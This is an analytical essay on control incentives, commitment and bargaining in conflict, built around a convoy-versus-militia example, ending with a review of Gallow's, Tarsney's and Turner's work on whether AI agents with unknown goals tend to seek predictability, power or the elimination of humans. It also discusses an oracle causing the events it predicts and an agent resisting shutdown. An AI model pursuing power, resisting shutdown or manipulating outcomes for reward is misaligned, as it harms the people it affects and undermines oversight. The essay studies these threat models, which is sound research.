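In the 2019 paper, a question-answering system earns a reward when its answer turns out to be correct. If people trust the system, a forecast that a company will go bankrupt could scare off investors and cause the bankruptcy. Because the system is rewarded only for accuracy, it gains from causing any event it can then predict, whether or not the event is good for anyone. Stuart Armstrong proposed removing this incentive with a coin flip. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets no reward even if the answer is correct, while on tails, nobody reads the answer and the system is rewarded for accuracy.

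Later work has mostly applied the test rather than changed it. *MONA* (2025) uses it to compare an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with one that optimizes only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of each step. The ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while the second agent, because its horizon is shorter, has one only on the state and reward of the current step.

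*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent can intend an outcome only if the same chain of arrows exists. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been just as happy with another act that guaranteed the outcome. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance intends to get the money but not to destroy the neighbor's car, even if he knows the car will burn too. By the same reasoning, a commander who posts a garrison to open a road might make the militia more predictable without intending to.

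Everitt and colleagues' two papers on control incentives cover only problems with a single decision, as does Ward and colleagues' result. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extended the test for the value of information to several decisions but left the value of control for future work. An influence diagram has only one decision maker. If the militia adapts to the garrison, the agent needs the multi-agent version that *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes.

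### The price of control

The 40-ton limit on what to give the wizard is right only for an agent with no other way to deal with the militia. With scouts who use 5 tons per trip, the agent already nets 85 tons, so it should give up at most 15 tons per trip for perfect control of the south road. An agent that gave up more would need another reason, such as valuing control for its own sake.

Supplies are only part of what the agent gives up for a garrison. Suppose the garrison fails on one trip in ten, and both roads are then blocked. If the agent doesn't find out in time, its average delivery on the south road falls from 100 tons to 92. Supplying the garrison takes 2 tons per trip, which leaves 90. The trucks that carry those supplies could have taken 5 tons per trip to another town, which leaves 85. The agent also nets 85 tons with scouts, so it would never recover the 200 tons needed to set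 up the garrison.

The plan can still be worthwhile if a patrol checks the road before each departure. The agent can then take the detour when the garrison has failed, which raises the average delivery from 92 tons to 95. The patrol is therefore worth up to 3 tons per trip. If it uses 1 ton, the garrison yields 87 tons per trip after all these deductions, 2 more than the scouts, and the gain makes up for the setup on the hundredth trip. In the earlier comparison, which left out failures and lost deliveries elsewhere, this happened on the sixteenth.

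The amount of traffic matters too. If three such convoys leave together each time, one scout's report can serve all three, and so can the garrison and its patrol. Scouting then leaves 265 tons per departure and the garrison leaves 277, so the garrison makes up for its setup on the seventeenth departure. The militia is no harder to predict than it was for a single convoy, but each convoy gains from having the road open more often.

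## Initiative and the control of other actors

So far in the convoy example, the militia has chosen its position without considering what the agent would do. Suppose instead that it reasons about the convoy as carefully as the agent does, and wants as little cargo as possible to reach the town. It can block exactly one road. The convoy still delivers 100 tons by an open road, 20 by a blocked one, and 50 by the detour.

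The result now depends on who moves first and what the other side can see. If the agent sends its trucks out in full view, the militia will block whichever road they take, so the agent does best to use the detour and deliver 50 tons. If both sides choose in secret, each should pick a road by tossing a coin, and the convoy delivers 60 tons on average. If the agent sees where the militia is before the trucks leave, the convoy takes the other road and delivers 100 tons.

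The initiative is therefore a handicap here. Acting first forces the militia to respond, but it responds by blocking the road. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game because whatever one side gains, the other loses. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) notes that moving first can never be an advantage in such a game between rational players with full information, so each side would rather wait for the other.

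The agent also does worse when it is predictable. If it takes the south road 60% of the time and the militia learns this, the militia blocks the south road and the average delivery falls from 60 tons to 52. At 62.5%, the convoy would do no better than on the detour. The agent could safely announce that it will toss a coin, as long as it hides the result. If an informant passes the chosen route to the militia with probability $r$, the average delivery by road is $60 - 40r$ tons, so the agent should switch to the detour when $r$ is above 0.25.

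If the agent knew that the militia would always toss a fair coin, it could take the south road every time and still average 60 tons. The agent randomizes only because the militia could exploit a habit.

### When acting first helps

Now suppose that both roads pass through a junction, and the militia must hold the junction to block either road. The agent can seize it first but loses 10 tons by doing so. Suppose also that the militia cares about its own losses as well as the convoy's, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

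If the militia fights for the junction, it has a 0.3 chance of taking it and stopping 80 tons, which is worth 24 tons to it on average. If it values its losses in the fight at 40 tons, it stands aside, and the convoy nets 90 tons. If it values them at only 10, it fights. When the fight costs the agent another 20 tons, the convoy's average falls to

$$0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 20 - 10 - 20 = 46$$

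Seizing the junction then leaves the agent worse off than taking the detour. If the agent doesn't know how the militia values its losses, seizing the junction beats the secret coin toss as long as the probability of a fight is below about 0.68.

A first move helps when the mover gains more from the change in the other side's best reply than it loses by making the move. Sending the trucks down the south road in full view changes the militia's best reply to the sender's disadvantage. Anyone who argues that armed forces should attack to gain the initiative therefore has to say how the enemy will respond.

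The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analyzed the favorable case in 1934, using two firms that choose how much to produce. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives a version in which each firm has only two choices. The first number in each pair is the first firm's profit.

| | Second firm makes the usual amount | Second firm cuts back |
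|---|---|---|
| First firm makes the usual amount | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| First firm makes more | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the first firm earns more by making the usual amount, whatever the second does. The second firm can work this out, so it also makes the usual amount, and each earns 6. But if the first firm can visibly make more before the second chooses, the second cuts back to earn 2 rather than 1, and the first earns 7.

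Schelling extended this idea to threats, promises and other commitments. He defines a strategic move as one that influences another person's choice by changing what that person expects one to do. In one of his examples, the player who moves last would normally choose a response that gives him 2 and his opponent 5. If he commits beforehand to pay a penalty of 5 for choosing that response, his opponent makes a different choice. He then gets 5, his opponent gets 2, and he never has to pay the penalty.

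An agent can gain by making one of its own options worse only when another player responds to the options it has left. An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy may withdraw. An agent that limits itself in this way wants the other side to predict its behavior correctly. If the militia thinks the guards might abandon the junction under fire, it has more reason to attack them.

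### First moves that are hard to see

Commitment works in these examples because the other side sees it. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight errors in observation can eliminate the first mover's advantage. Suppose the second firm gets a report of the first firm's output that is wrong 1% of the time. If the second firm were certain that the first always made more, it would dismiss any report to the contrary as a mistake and cut back anyway. The first firm could then make the usual amount and earn 10 instead of 7. The second firm therefore can't be certain, and if neither firm randomizes, each earns 6 in the only equilibrium.

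The agent faces the same temptation at the junction. If the militia were sure the agent always seized it, the agent could stay away, save the 10 tons and still have open roads.

But the result depends on ruling out randomization. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to Stackelberg's when errors are rare. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, points out that Bagwell himself had noted such an equilibrium. With 1% errors in the two-firm game, the first firm produces more 99.5% of the time. The second firm cuts back if the first is reported to have produced more, and otherwise produces the usual amount about 76% of the time. The first firm earns an average of 6.98, so it keeps almost all of its advantage. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable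 Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that with more players, too, at least one of the outcomes possible without errors almost always remains possible when errors are small.

Experiments also give little reason to expect the first mover's advantage to vanish. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a test of four versions of a game like Bagwell's, varying the quality of the second mover's signal. Among experienced players, the results did not support Bagwell's prediction.

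A small cost of observing the leader can have the same effect as errors. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a little to observe the leader, both earn what they would if the follower couldn't see the leader's move. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer reply that such results hold only if the follower is certain what the leader will do, since a follower with any doubt might pay to look. Their reply seems right for the militia, which would probably send someone to check whether the agent had enough men to hold the junction.

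Guards can keep the militia out of the junction whether or not it knows they are there. But if it doesn't know, it may get into a fight that both sides would have avoided, and the agent nets 46 tons on average instead of 90. The agent therefore has a reason to make the guards easy to see.

### When information hurts its holder

In the two-firm game, the second firm earns 6 if it can't see the first firm's output, but only 2 if it can and the first firm knows this. The second firm would therefore give up as much as 4 to convince the first firm that it can't see. Free information never hurts a lone agent, so the loss must come from the first firm knowing that the second can see its output.

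Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer identify it by keeping the first firm's knowledge fixed. In their version, chance decides whether the second firm can see, and the first firm knows only the probability $p$ that the second can.

| Probability that the second firm can see | Second firm's profit if it can see | Second firm's profit if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2/3 | 6 | 6 |
| Between 2/3 and 3/4 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
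| 3/4 or more | 2 | 2 |

At any given $p$, the second firm does at least as well when it can see what the first firm does as when it cannot. But its profit falls as $p$ rises, because the first firm's belief that it is being watched makes it bolder.

The example doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because Good's proof compares an informed agent with an uninformed one that faces the same probabilities. In a game, some of those probabilities are about what the other player will do, and they can change when the other player learns that the agent is informed. The theorem still applies to information the agent acquires in secret. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer add that in zero-sum games, extra information can't lower its holder's equilibrium payoff even if the other side knows about it. The convoy agent therefore has no reason to refuse a free scout against a militia that only wants the convoy to fail.

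Ignorance can protect someone from a threat. Schelling imagines twenty men held up by a robber with six bullets. They could threaten to rush him, but the threat would be useless if he didn't understand their language. His ignorance makes him safer, provided they know he can't understand them.

Information can also do harm if it arrives before people have made an agreement. Suppose one of two towns will harvest 100 tons and the other only 20, with equal odds of either being the lucky one. If they agree beforehand to share, each gets 60 tons for certain. If everyone learns which harvest will fail before they agree, the lucky town has no reason to share. Each town then faces an even chance of 100 tons or 20, the same gamble as the original convoy on the south road. With square-root utility, it would give up as much as 7.6 tons to keep the news from coming out early. A risk-neutral town would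 not mind the news, because its average is 60 tons either way.

Hirshleifer (1971) made this argument about markets in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. He found that someone who learns the future before anyone else can profit by trading on it, while risk-averse traders might pay to keep the same news from becoming public before they have traded. A town that secretly learned its harvest was safe could refuse to share, and one that learned its harvest would fail could still propose the agreement.

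Hirshleifer also notes that public news can help people make better investments, and this gain must be weighed against the added risk. *The Two Faces of Information* models the same trade-off for a whole economy. Public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but makes it harder for them to share risk, so it can leave them worse off even when it is free and precise.

### Watching, bargaining, constraining or removing

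An agent that finds another actor unpredictable can watch it, bargain with it, constrain it or remove it. Most conflicts destroy something, so both sides could gain by bargaining to avoid the fight and sharing what they save. Bargaining can't help both sides in a zero-sum game.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses this point to ask why rational states ever fight. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Each can instead go to war at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning the whole amount. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose state A wins with probability $p$, and war costs the two states $c_A$ and $c_B$, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. If both are risk-neutral, they prefer any settlement that gives A a share $x$ with

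$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

Such shares exist whenever war is costly. The range is wider if the states are risk-averse, because a settlement also spares them the gamble. The unpredictability of battle therefore does not in itself give a risk-neutral state a reason to fight or to avoid fighting.

The same applies to the convoy if we leave out the junction and assume that the militia wants the cargo itself. The militia keeps whatever it stops, but loses 15 tons per trip by blocking a road. When both sides choose in secret, it captures 40 tons on average and nets 25. Both sides would be better off if the agent paid a toll of between 25 and 40 tons for open roads.

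Scouts would improve the agent's bargaining position. Suppose the scouts use 5 tons per trip and find the militia only half the time because it hides well. The convoy nets 75 tons on average, and the militia nets only 5 after the cost of blocking. Any toll between 5 and 25 tons therefore benefits both sides. If they split the difference at 15, the agent nets 85 tons, compared with 67.5 if they split the difference when it has no scouts. The scouts are worth having even if they never leave the depot, as long as the militia believes the agent would send them.

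The agent could also set up the earlier garrison on the south road, using 200 tons at first and then 2 tons per trip. Or it could use 300 tons to attack the militia, with a 0.8 chance of driving it away for good. If the attack fails, the agent goes back to using scouts.

| Approach | Net tons per trip after setup | Total over 10 trips | Total over 40 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 60 | 600 | 2,400 |
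| Watch with scouts | 75 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Pay a toll of 15 tons | 85 | 850 | 3,400 |
| Constrain with a garrison | 98 | 780 | 3,720 |
| Attack | 95 | 650 | 3,500 |

The toll is best for an operation of up to 15 trips, and the garrison is best for a longer one. The attack is never best, because the garrison is cheaper to set up and better per trip. Even an attack that was certain to succeed would need more than 50 trips to do better than the garrison.

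Removing the other side is more attractive when living with it uses more resources. *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, includes the costs of peace among the reasons that rational actors might fight. If the garrison used 10 tons per trip instead of 2, an attack certain to succeed would become the better option after 10 trips. The agent would be attacking to save the tonnage used by the garrison, even though the garrison already kept the road open.

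### Why bargains fail

The usual explanation for war is that each side expects to gain more from fighting than from leaving things as they are. Fearon objects that this doesn't explain why the two sides can't find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, and he offers two main explanations for that failure.

One cause of breakdown is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose the agent has no scouts and doesn't know whether blocking a road costs the militia 15 tons or 35. The militia would accept a toll of just over 25 tons in either case, leaving the agent with about 75. It would accept a toll of just over 5 only if its cost is 35. The agent would end up with about 95 tons if the militia accepted this lower toll, and an average of 60 if it refused. The low offer is better on average if the probability of the high cost is above about 0.43. The agent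 then risks a breakdown even though it knows the militia would accept the higher toll.

Asking the militia wouldn't help, because it would claim the low cost in either case. Fearon describes how German leaders discounted Russia's warnings in July 1914 because they expected Russia to bluff. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, who had no reason to believe its claims, and revealing its plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

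Fearon's other answer is that the sides may be unable to commit to an agreement. The militia could take the toll and then block the road anyway. Paying after each convoy arrives would reduce this risk, since the militia would lose later tolls by cheating. But repeated dealings don't help if a single betrayal could destroy the other side. In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.75. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either state, and no division of $100 can give both that much. Both would rather split the money evenly than fight an ordinary war worth $30 to each, but neither can trust the other not to attack.

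Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. First-strike advantages more plausibly raise the risk of war by shrinking the range of agreements that both sides would keep, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome. He also distinguishes a better chance of winning from a wider spread of outcomes. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, a state that cares most about survival may become less willing to fight.

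Some disputes seem to allow no compromise because the thing at stake, such as a bridge that two forces both want, can't be divided. Fearon finds this less convincing as a separate explanation for war, because the sides could take turns, pay compensation or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. A coin toss for the bridge could give each side the same odds as a battle without the casualties, but the loser would still have its soldiers and might fight anyway.

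### Acting before power shifts

A commitment problem can give even a risk-neutral agent a strong reason to act early. Suppose the agent and the militia are disputing a road that will carry 100 tons a month for 11 months. Whoever wins a fight gets all of the traffic, and fighting costs each side 100 tons. The agent would win today with probability 0.8, so fighting now is worth

$$0.8 \times 1{,}100 - 100 = 780$$

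Next month the militia will receive mortars, and the agent's chance of winning will fall to 0.3. A fight over the last ten months would then be worth 200 tons to the agent, so a militia that bargained hard could offer little more than that for peace. Even if the militia gave up all of this month's traffic, peace now would be worth about 300 tons to the agent, 480 less than fighting now.

Both sides would prefer a lasting agreement that gave the agent 80 tons a month. The agent would get 880 tons, and the militia would get 220 instead of the 120 it could expect from fighting now. But the militia can't credibly promise to keep such an agreement, because once it has the mortars it will be able to demand more, and the agent will have to give in.

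In Fearon's general model, two states divide something in every period, and the rising state's chance of winning a war increases from $p_1$ to $p_2$ after the first. If the declining state's cost of war is $c_B$ and each period counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before, the declining state attacks when

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2$$

The declining state has more reason to attack when the shift in power is larger, and less when war would be more destructive. The condition for attack requires neither risk aversion nor uncertainty about what the rising state wants. The declining state attacks because it foresees the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the rising state to attack. Better forecasts of the other side's growth could therefore make war more likely.

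The model gives the rising side all the bargaining power, which strengthens the motive to attack. In the convoy version, the agent fights now if its later chance of winning will be below 0.78. If the two sides would instead evenly split the savings from avoiding a later war, the agent fights only if that chance will be below 0.68.

The rising side can sometimes prevent the attack by giving up part of its new strength. If the militia left its mortars with a neutral party, the agent's chance of winning would stay at 0.8, and the militia could keep the peace by giving up most of this month's traffic. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of compensation, in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, as an example of this. He also thinks fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914 but would not have caused the war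 by itself.

### Control and resistance

An agent's attempt to control the other side can also make that side's behavior harder to predict. Suppose the militia has always blocked the north road to protect its own villages, and takes no interest in the convoy. The agent can rely on the south road and deliver 100 tons every time. If it raids the militia's camp anyway, the militia may scatter and start trying to stop the convoy, which gives it a reason to choose which road to block by tossing a coin each night. The average delivery then falls to 60 tons.

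A side that expects an attack also has a reason to hide. If the militia's extra caution lowers the scouts' chance of finding it from a half to a quarter, the convoy with scouts nets an average of 65 tons instead of 75. Any gain from an attempt at control has to make up for this loss as well.

An actor may resist even when the immediate stakes don't justify it. Fearon suggests that a small state or group, such as the Finns or the Chechens, may fight a losing war to earn a reputation for being hard to subjugate. The militia that valued its losses at 40 tons would have lost 16 tons on average by fighting for the junction. But if a reputation for resistance is worth more than 16 tons to the militia in its dealings with other forces, it fights, and the agent nets 46 tons instead of the 90 it expected.

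Some kinds of control are especially hard to obtain by bargaining because they would strengthen the agent in the next bargain. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defense of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of its main reasons was fear that he would use them to press for more. For the same reason, the militia might sell the convoy safe passage but refuse to sell the junction, since an agent that held the junction could stop paying tolls. If the agent only needs to get its trucks through, it may get better terms by leaving the junction under neutral control.

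## Whether most possible goals favour leaving less to chance

Every version of the convoy agent so far has had a known mission, and its reasons for wanting predictability or control came from that mission and from its situation. Another argument is that if most possible goals would lead an agent to choose predictable futures, we could expect it to seek predictability even if we didn't know its goal.

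Bostrom claims that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue self-preservation, resources and a few other things because these are useful for a wide range of goals. He calls this instrumental convergence. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He finds that an agent with unknown goals has no general leaning toward acquiring resources or protecting itself, but does lean toward acts that leave less to chance.

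### Random desires

Gallow describes the future as a finite list of worlds, each a way things might turn out. An agent's desires assign a number $D(W)$ to each world $W$. The agent knows these numbers and maximizes expected utility, using $P_A(W)$ as the probability of $W$ given act $A$.

An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals has to treat the values $D(W)$ as random. Gallow assumes that this observer expects the same value from every world, considers values equally far above and below that expectation equally likely, and learns nothing about one world's value from another's.

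He measures how little an act leaves to chance by the root of the summed squared probabilities:

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

The measure is 1 if the act is certain to lead to one particular world, and $1/\sqrt{k}$ if it could lead to any of $k$ equally likely worlds. Like entropy, it describes how concentrated the probabilities are. These are probabilities of whole histories, not of the result of a mission.

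According to Gallow's proposition 3, random desires are equally likely to favour either of two acts, however much each leaves to chance. Suppose some desires make act $A$ better than act $B$. If we reflect every world's value around the average, so that a world 5 units above it moves to 5 units below, $B$ becomes better than $A$ by the same amount. The reflected desires are as likely as the originals, so random desires are as likely to favour $B$ as $A$.

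Proposition 4 matters when the agent has three or more acts to choose from, and it needs two further assumptions. First, the observer's probabilities for each world's value must follow a bell curve, with the same spread for every world. Second, the description of each world must be detailed enough to include the act, so that no two acts can lead to the same world. Gallow calls a choice among such worlds a grand-world decision. Under these assumptions, the less an act leaves to chance, the more likely the agent is to choose it.

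By Proposition 5, an agent facing a grand-world decision with $n$ acts chooses any given act with a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. This minimum does not require the bell curve.

### Why the predictable act comes first more often

Suppose an agent can choose among three acts. The first is certain to lead to a particular world, the second leads to one of two equally likely worlds, and the third leads to one of four equally likely worlds. The observer expects the same utility from all three but is least sure about the first, because its utility depends on how much the agent values a single world, which could be wonderful or terrible. The utility of the third is the average of four values, so the good and bad values tend to cancel.

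If a single world's value has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an act's expected utility has a standard deviation of $\sigma \lVert P_A \rVert$. An act with a larger standard deviation is more likely to rank first for the agent, and also more likely to rank last.

| Possible worlds | Measure | Best of the three | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Two | 0.707 | 33% | 34% | 33% |
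| Four | 0.5 | 29% | 42% | 29% |

The chances of coming first match the figures Gallow gives for his own illustration. When only two of these acts are compared, each is equally likely to be preferred. But the certain act's wins over the other two tend to occur together, because an agent that strongly values the one world it leads to will usually prefer that act to both of the others.

The propositions also limit how large the effect can be. No act can be the agent's choice more than half the time, since even a single rival beats it half the time. An act that could lead to an enormous number of equally likely worlds has an expected utility very close to the average, so it comes first only if all its rivals are below average. Each rival is below average half the time, which gives a minimum of 25% when there are two rivals.

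### How much depends on the assumptions

The next table gives the chance that each act ranks first under different assumptions about the agent's values. In every row, the values of worlds that result from different acts are independent. In the last two rows, each world is worth either 1 or 0, and the agent breaks ties at random.

| Values of the worlds | One world | Two worlds | Four worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
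| Bell curve, all independent | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Bell curve, correlation of 0.5 within each act | 35% | 33% | 32% |
| Bell curve, identical within each act | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Each world has a 90% chance of being worth 1 | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| Each world has a 10% chance of being worth 1 | 26% | 33% | 41% |

Independence is a strange assumption for any goal that people would recognize, because it makes an agent as likely to care about a misplaced grain of sand as about a famine. If nothing else is uncertain, drawing the order of the convoy's six trucks from a hat lowers the measure from 1 to 0.04, but an agent that cares only about tonnage values all 720 possible histories equally. The bias weakens as the values of an act's possible histories become more alike, and it disappears when those values are equal.

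The shape of the distribution matters even more. Tarsney calls an agent easy to please if it finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible. Such an agent, shown in the fourth row, chooses the certain act most often, because that act has only one chance of including a bad world. A hard-to-please agent, shown in the last row, finds most outcomes nearly as bad as possible. It chooses the act with four possible worlds most often, because that act has four chances of including a good one. This agent's values are not symmetric around their average, so even proposition 3 fails. When the certain act is the only alternative, the agent chooses the four-world act about 60% of the time.

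An agent's preference for certainty also depends on whether worlds include the act itself. Suppose an agent can bring about one world for certain, bring about another for certain, or toss a coin between them. In a small-world decision, it cares only about which of the two it ends up in, so it never strictly prefers the coin. In a grand-world decision, where the act is part of the world, it might prefer the coin because it likes not knowing what the future will bring. If the three acts lead to separate worlds with independent values, the agent prefers the coin 30% of the time. Gallow favours grand worlds because real agents may care about how an outcome comes about. A mission judged only by tons is a small-world goal, since 100 tons are worth the same whichever route is taken.

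Such an agent may still choose a gamble. The coin toss never beats every other option because the agent could instead choose any of its results with certainty. The convoy agent has no guaranteed way of delivering 100 tons, so it gambles on the south road.

### A bias in our estimate

The percentages describe what an observer should expect from an agent with unknown goals. If a thousand agents with random desires were each offered the original three acts, about 380 would choose the certain act because it leads to a world they like, and about 380 others would rank it last because it leads to a world they dislike. None of them would accept a lower expected utility to leave less to chance. The group can therefore lean toward the predictable act even if no agent in it values predictability itself.

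Once we know an agent's mission, we can work out its choice directly. The convoy agent, for example, takes the south road even though that road's tonnage is the least predictable of the three.

Even slight knowledge of the goal can outweigh the bias. Suppose the only options are the certain act and the four-world act, and the observer learns that the kind of world the four-world act leads to is usually better for the agent by half a standard deviation. The probability that the agent prefers the four-world act then rises from 50% to 67%. Gallow assumes random desires only to give Bostrom's argument a fair hearing, and notes that someone might expect a system trained for a particular task to be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

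### Eliminating other agents

A reader objected to Gallow that if other people make the future hard to foresee, a bias toward leaving less to chance might seem to favor getting rid of them. Gallow replied in part that a bias only makes one choice more likely than another. He gives the example of people asked to pick a number between one and one billion, who are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but unlikely to say either. Similarly, an agent could be unlikely to eliminate humanity even if it is more likely to do that than to take up gardening.

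This describes proposition 4 fairly, since the proposition gives the direction of the effect but not its size. But the effect isn't necessarily small. Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 acts, and one of them has twice the measure of each of the others. With normally distributed desires, that act comes first between 5% and 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random pick. If its measure is ten times as high, it comes first about 37% of the time. The case against the objection therefore depends on whether eliminating other agents would leave much less to chance than anything else the agent could do.

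Gallow gives reasons to doubt that attacking humans would leave less to chance. It is unclear whether a world without humans would be more predictable. Even if it were, people would resist, and attacking leaves the course of that resistance to chance. Suppose that leaving people alone leads to one of 16 equally likely histories, for a measure of 0.25. Suppose also that nothing is uncertain once they are gone, but that the fight to remove them could go in 20 equally likely ways. The measure of attacking is then 0.22, so attacking leaves more to chance. If the fight could go in only nine ways, the measure would be 0.33 and the bias would favor attacking.

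The same reasoning applies to other means on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own intelligence may not know what it will choose afterwards, so the improvement could leave more to chance. If the agent is unusually disruptive, even its survival could make the future harder to predict.

### Wanting more choices

Gallow also found a bias toward acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees one of ten prizes each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Its desires for the prizes are random and independent. The first prize has a 10% chance of being its favorite, so there is a 90% chance that the agent waits on the first day. The reason is similar to the one for option value, except that here the agent knows what it wants and we don't.

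An agent that can commit to a whole plan at the start waits just as often in this example, because nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. In other decisions, the size of the effect may depend on whether the agent commits to a plan or chooses afresh at each stage while predicting its own later choices.

This bias doesn't always protect the agent, because it favours acts that could lead to more choices, not acts that guarantee them. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Nearly all the available plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent that has random desires and commits to a plan based on them will probably play.

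This bias can also work against eliminating other agents. People constantly make demands, offers and threats that require a response, so a future without them might contain fewer decisions. But people might also shut the agent down, leaving it with no decisions. Gallow doesn't claim to know which consideration is stronger, or how this bias compares with the one toward leaving less to chance.

A commenter on Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that his results leave out the main reason for wanting control. The commenter argued that better technology would make most random goals for a long future easier to achieve, so most agents would develop it early. Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases. More plans begin with developing technology, because technology opens up more choices, but those plans are also less predictable. He didn't know which bias would be stronger.

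The commenter answered that technology could be worth developing even if it affected neither the number of choices nor their predictability. For example, suppose an agent can either make one of two small changes to the world, or build a tool and then make one of two large changes, and all four results are certain. If similar worlds have similar values, the two small changes are worth about the same, while the two large ones can differ greatly. The agent builds the tool if the better large change is worth more than the small ones. This happens two-thirds of the time if the value of each large change and the shared value of the small pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. A particular large change is still equally likely to be better or worse than a particular small one.

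If all four values were independent, the agent would build the tool only half the time. Assuming that similar worlds have similar values therefore strengthens the case for control, but it weakens the bias toward leaving less to chance when the similar worlds are ones that the same act could lead to. So arguments about control don't automatically support the claim that an agent with unknown goals would prefer predictability.

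### Ranking options by power

Tarsney accepts that earlier arguments for instrumental convergence are incomplete, but thinks they contain some truth. He assumes less than Gallow about random goals. He assumes that swapping utilities among outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, that every range of utility functions has a nonzero probability, and that the agent isn't indifferent among all outcomes. He doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

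He defines an agent's power as the set of probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about, and distinguishes three grades of convergence. A goal is weakly convergent if an agent with random desires is always at least as likely to choose an option that ranks higher by that goal as one that ranks lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher option, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to do so.

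Suppose one road lets an agent choose between outcomes $a$ and $b$, and a second lets it choose among $a$, $b$ and $c$. If the agent likes $c$ best, it takes the second road. Otherwise it is indifferent and picks a road at random. Leaving aside ties between outcomes, it takes the second road two-thirds of the time. Power of this kind, where one option offers everything another does and more, is strictly convergent. It becomes absolutely convergent if the extra power lets the agent shift the probabilities of outcomes slightly in any direction, as more money or energy might. The agent would then accept some small risk to get it.

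Real options usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore also compares sets of options after relabeling their outcomes, so that control over $a$ and $b$ can count as equal to control over $c$ and $d$. If a relabeled copy of the smaller set fits inside the larger one with room on every side, the agent is still more likely to choose the larger set. Without that room, the agent may be equally likely to choose either.

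Even with relabeling, no ranking of all options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Tarsney's proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each.

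| Agent's values | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent in the top row wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent in the bottom row wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Which option an agent with random goals is more likely to choose depends on how common each kind of agent is. Predictability doesn't determine the choice either, because the easy-to-please agent prefers ruling out one outcome even though favoring one leaves slightly less to chance (a measure of 0.35 compared with 0.33).

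Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer could do better than that, whatever its goals. An agent that now expects a utility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 would gamble on absolute power if the chance of failure was below 50%, even if failure meant the worst outcome. An agent that already expects 0.95 would accept at most a 5% chance of the same failure. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, but in a world of many strong actors, where nobody can hope to get even that and seeking power requires large sacrifices, we can predict much less from the argument about what an agent will do.

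An agent with absolute power could predict the outcome perfectly, because it could choose whichever outcome it liked best. That certainty would add nothing to the value of the power. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could have whatever toppings he asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has a reason to remove the others. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open when such conflict would give agents with most goals a reason to disempower others.

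### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, reach a related result by counting. Their agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. They measure a state's power by the best future rewards the agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If one state offers a relabeled copy of a second state's options, and perhaps other options too, the first has at least as much power as the second under at least half of the ways of rearranging the rewards among states.

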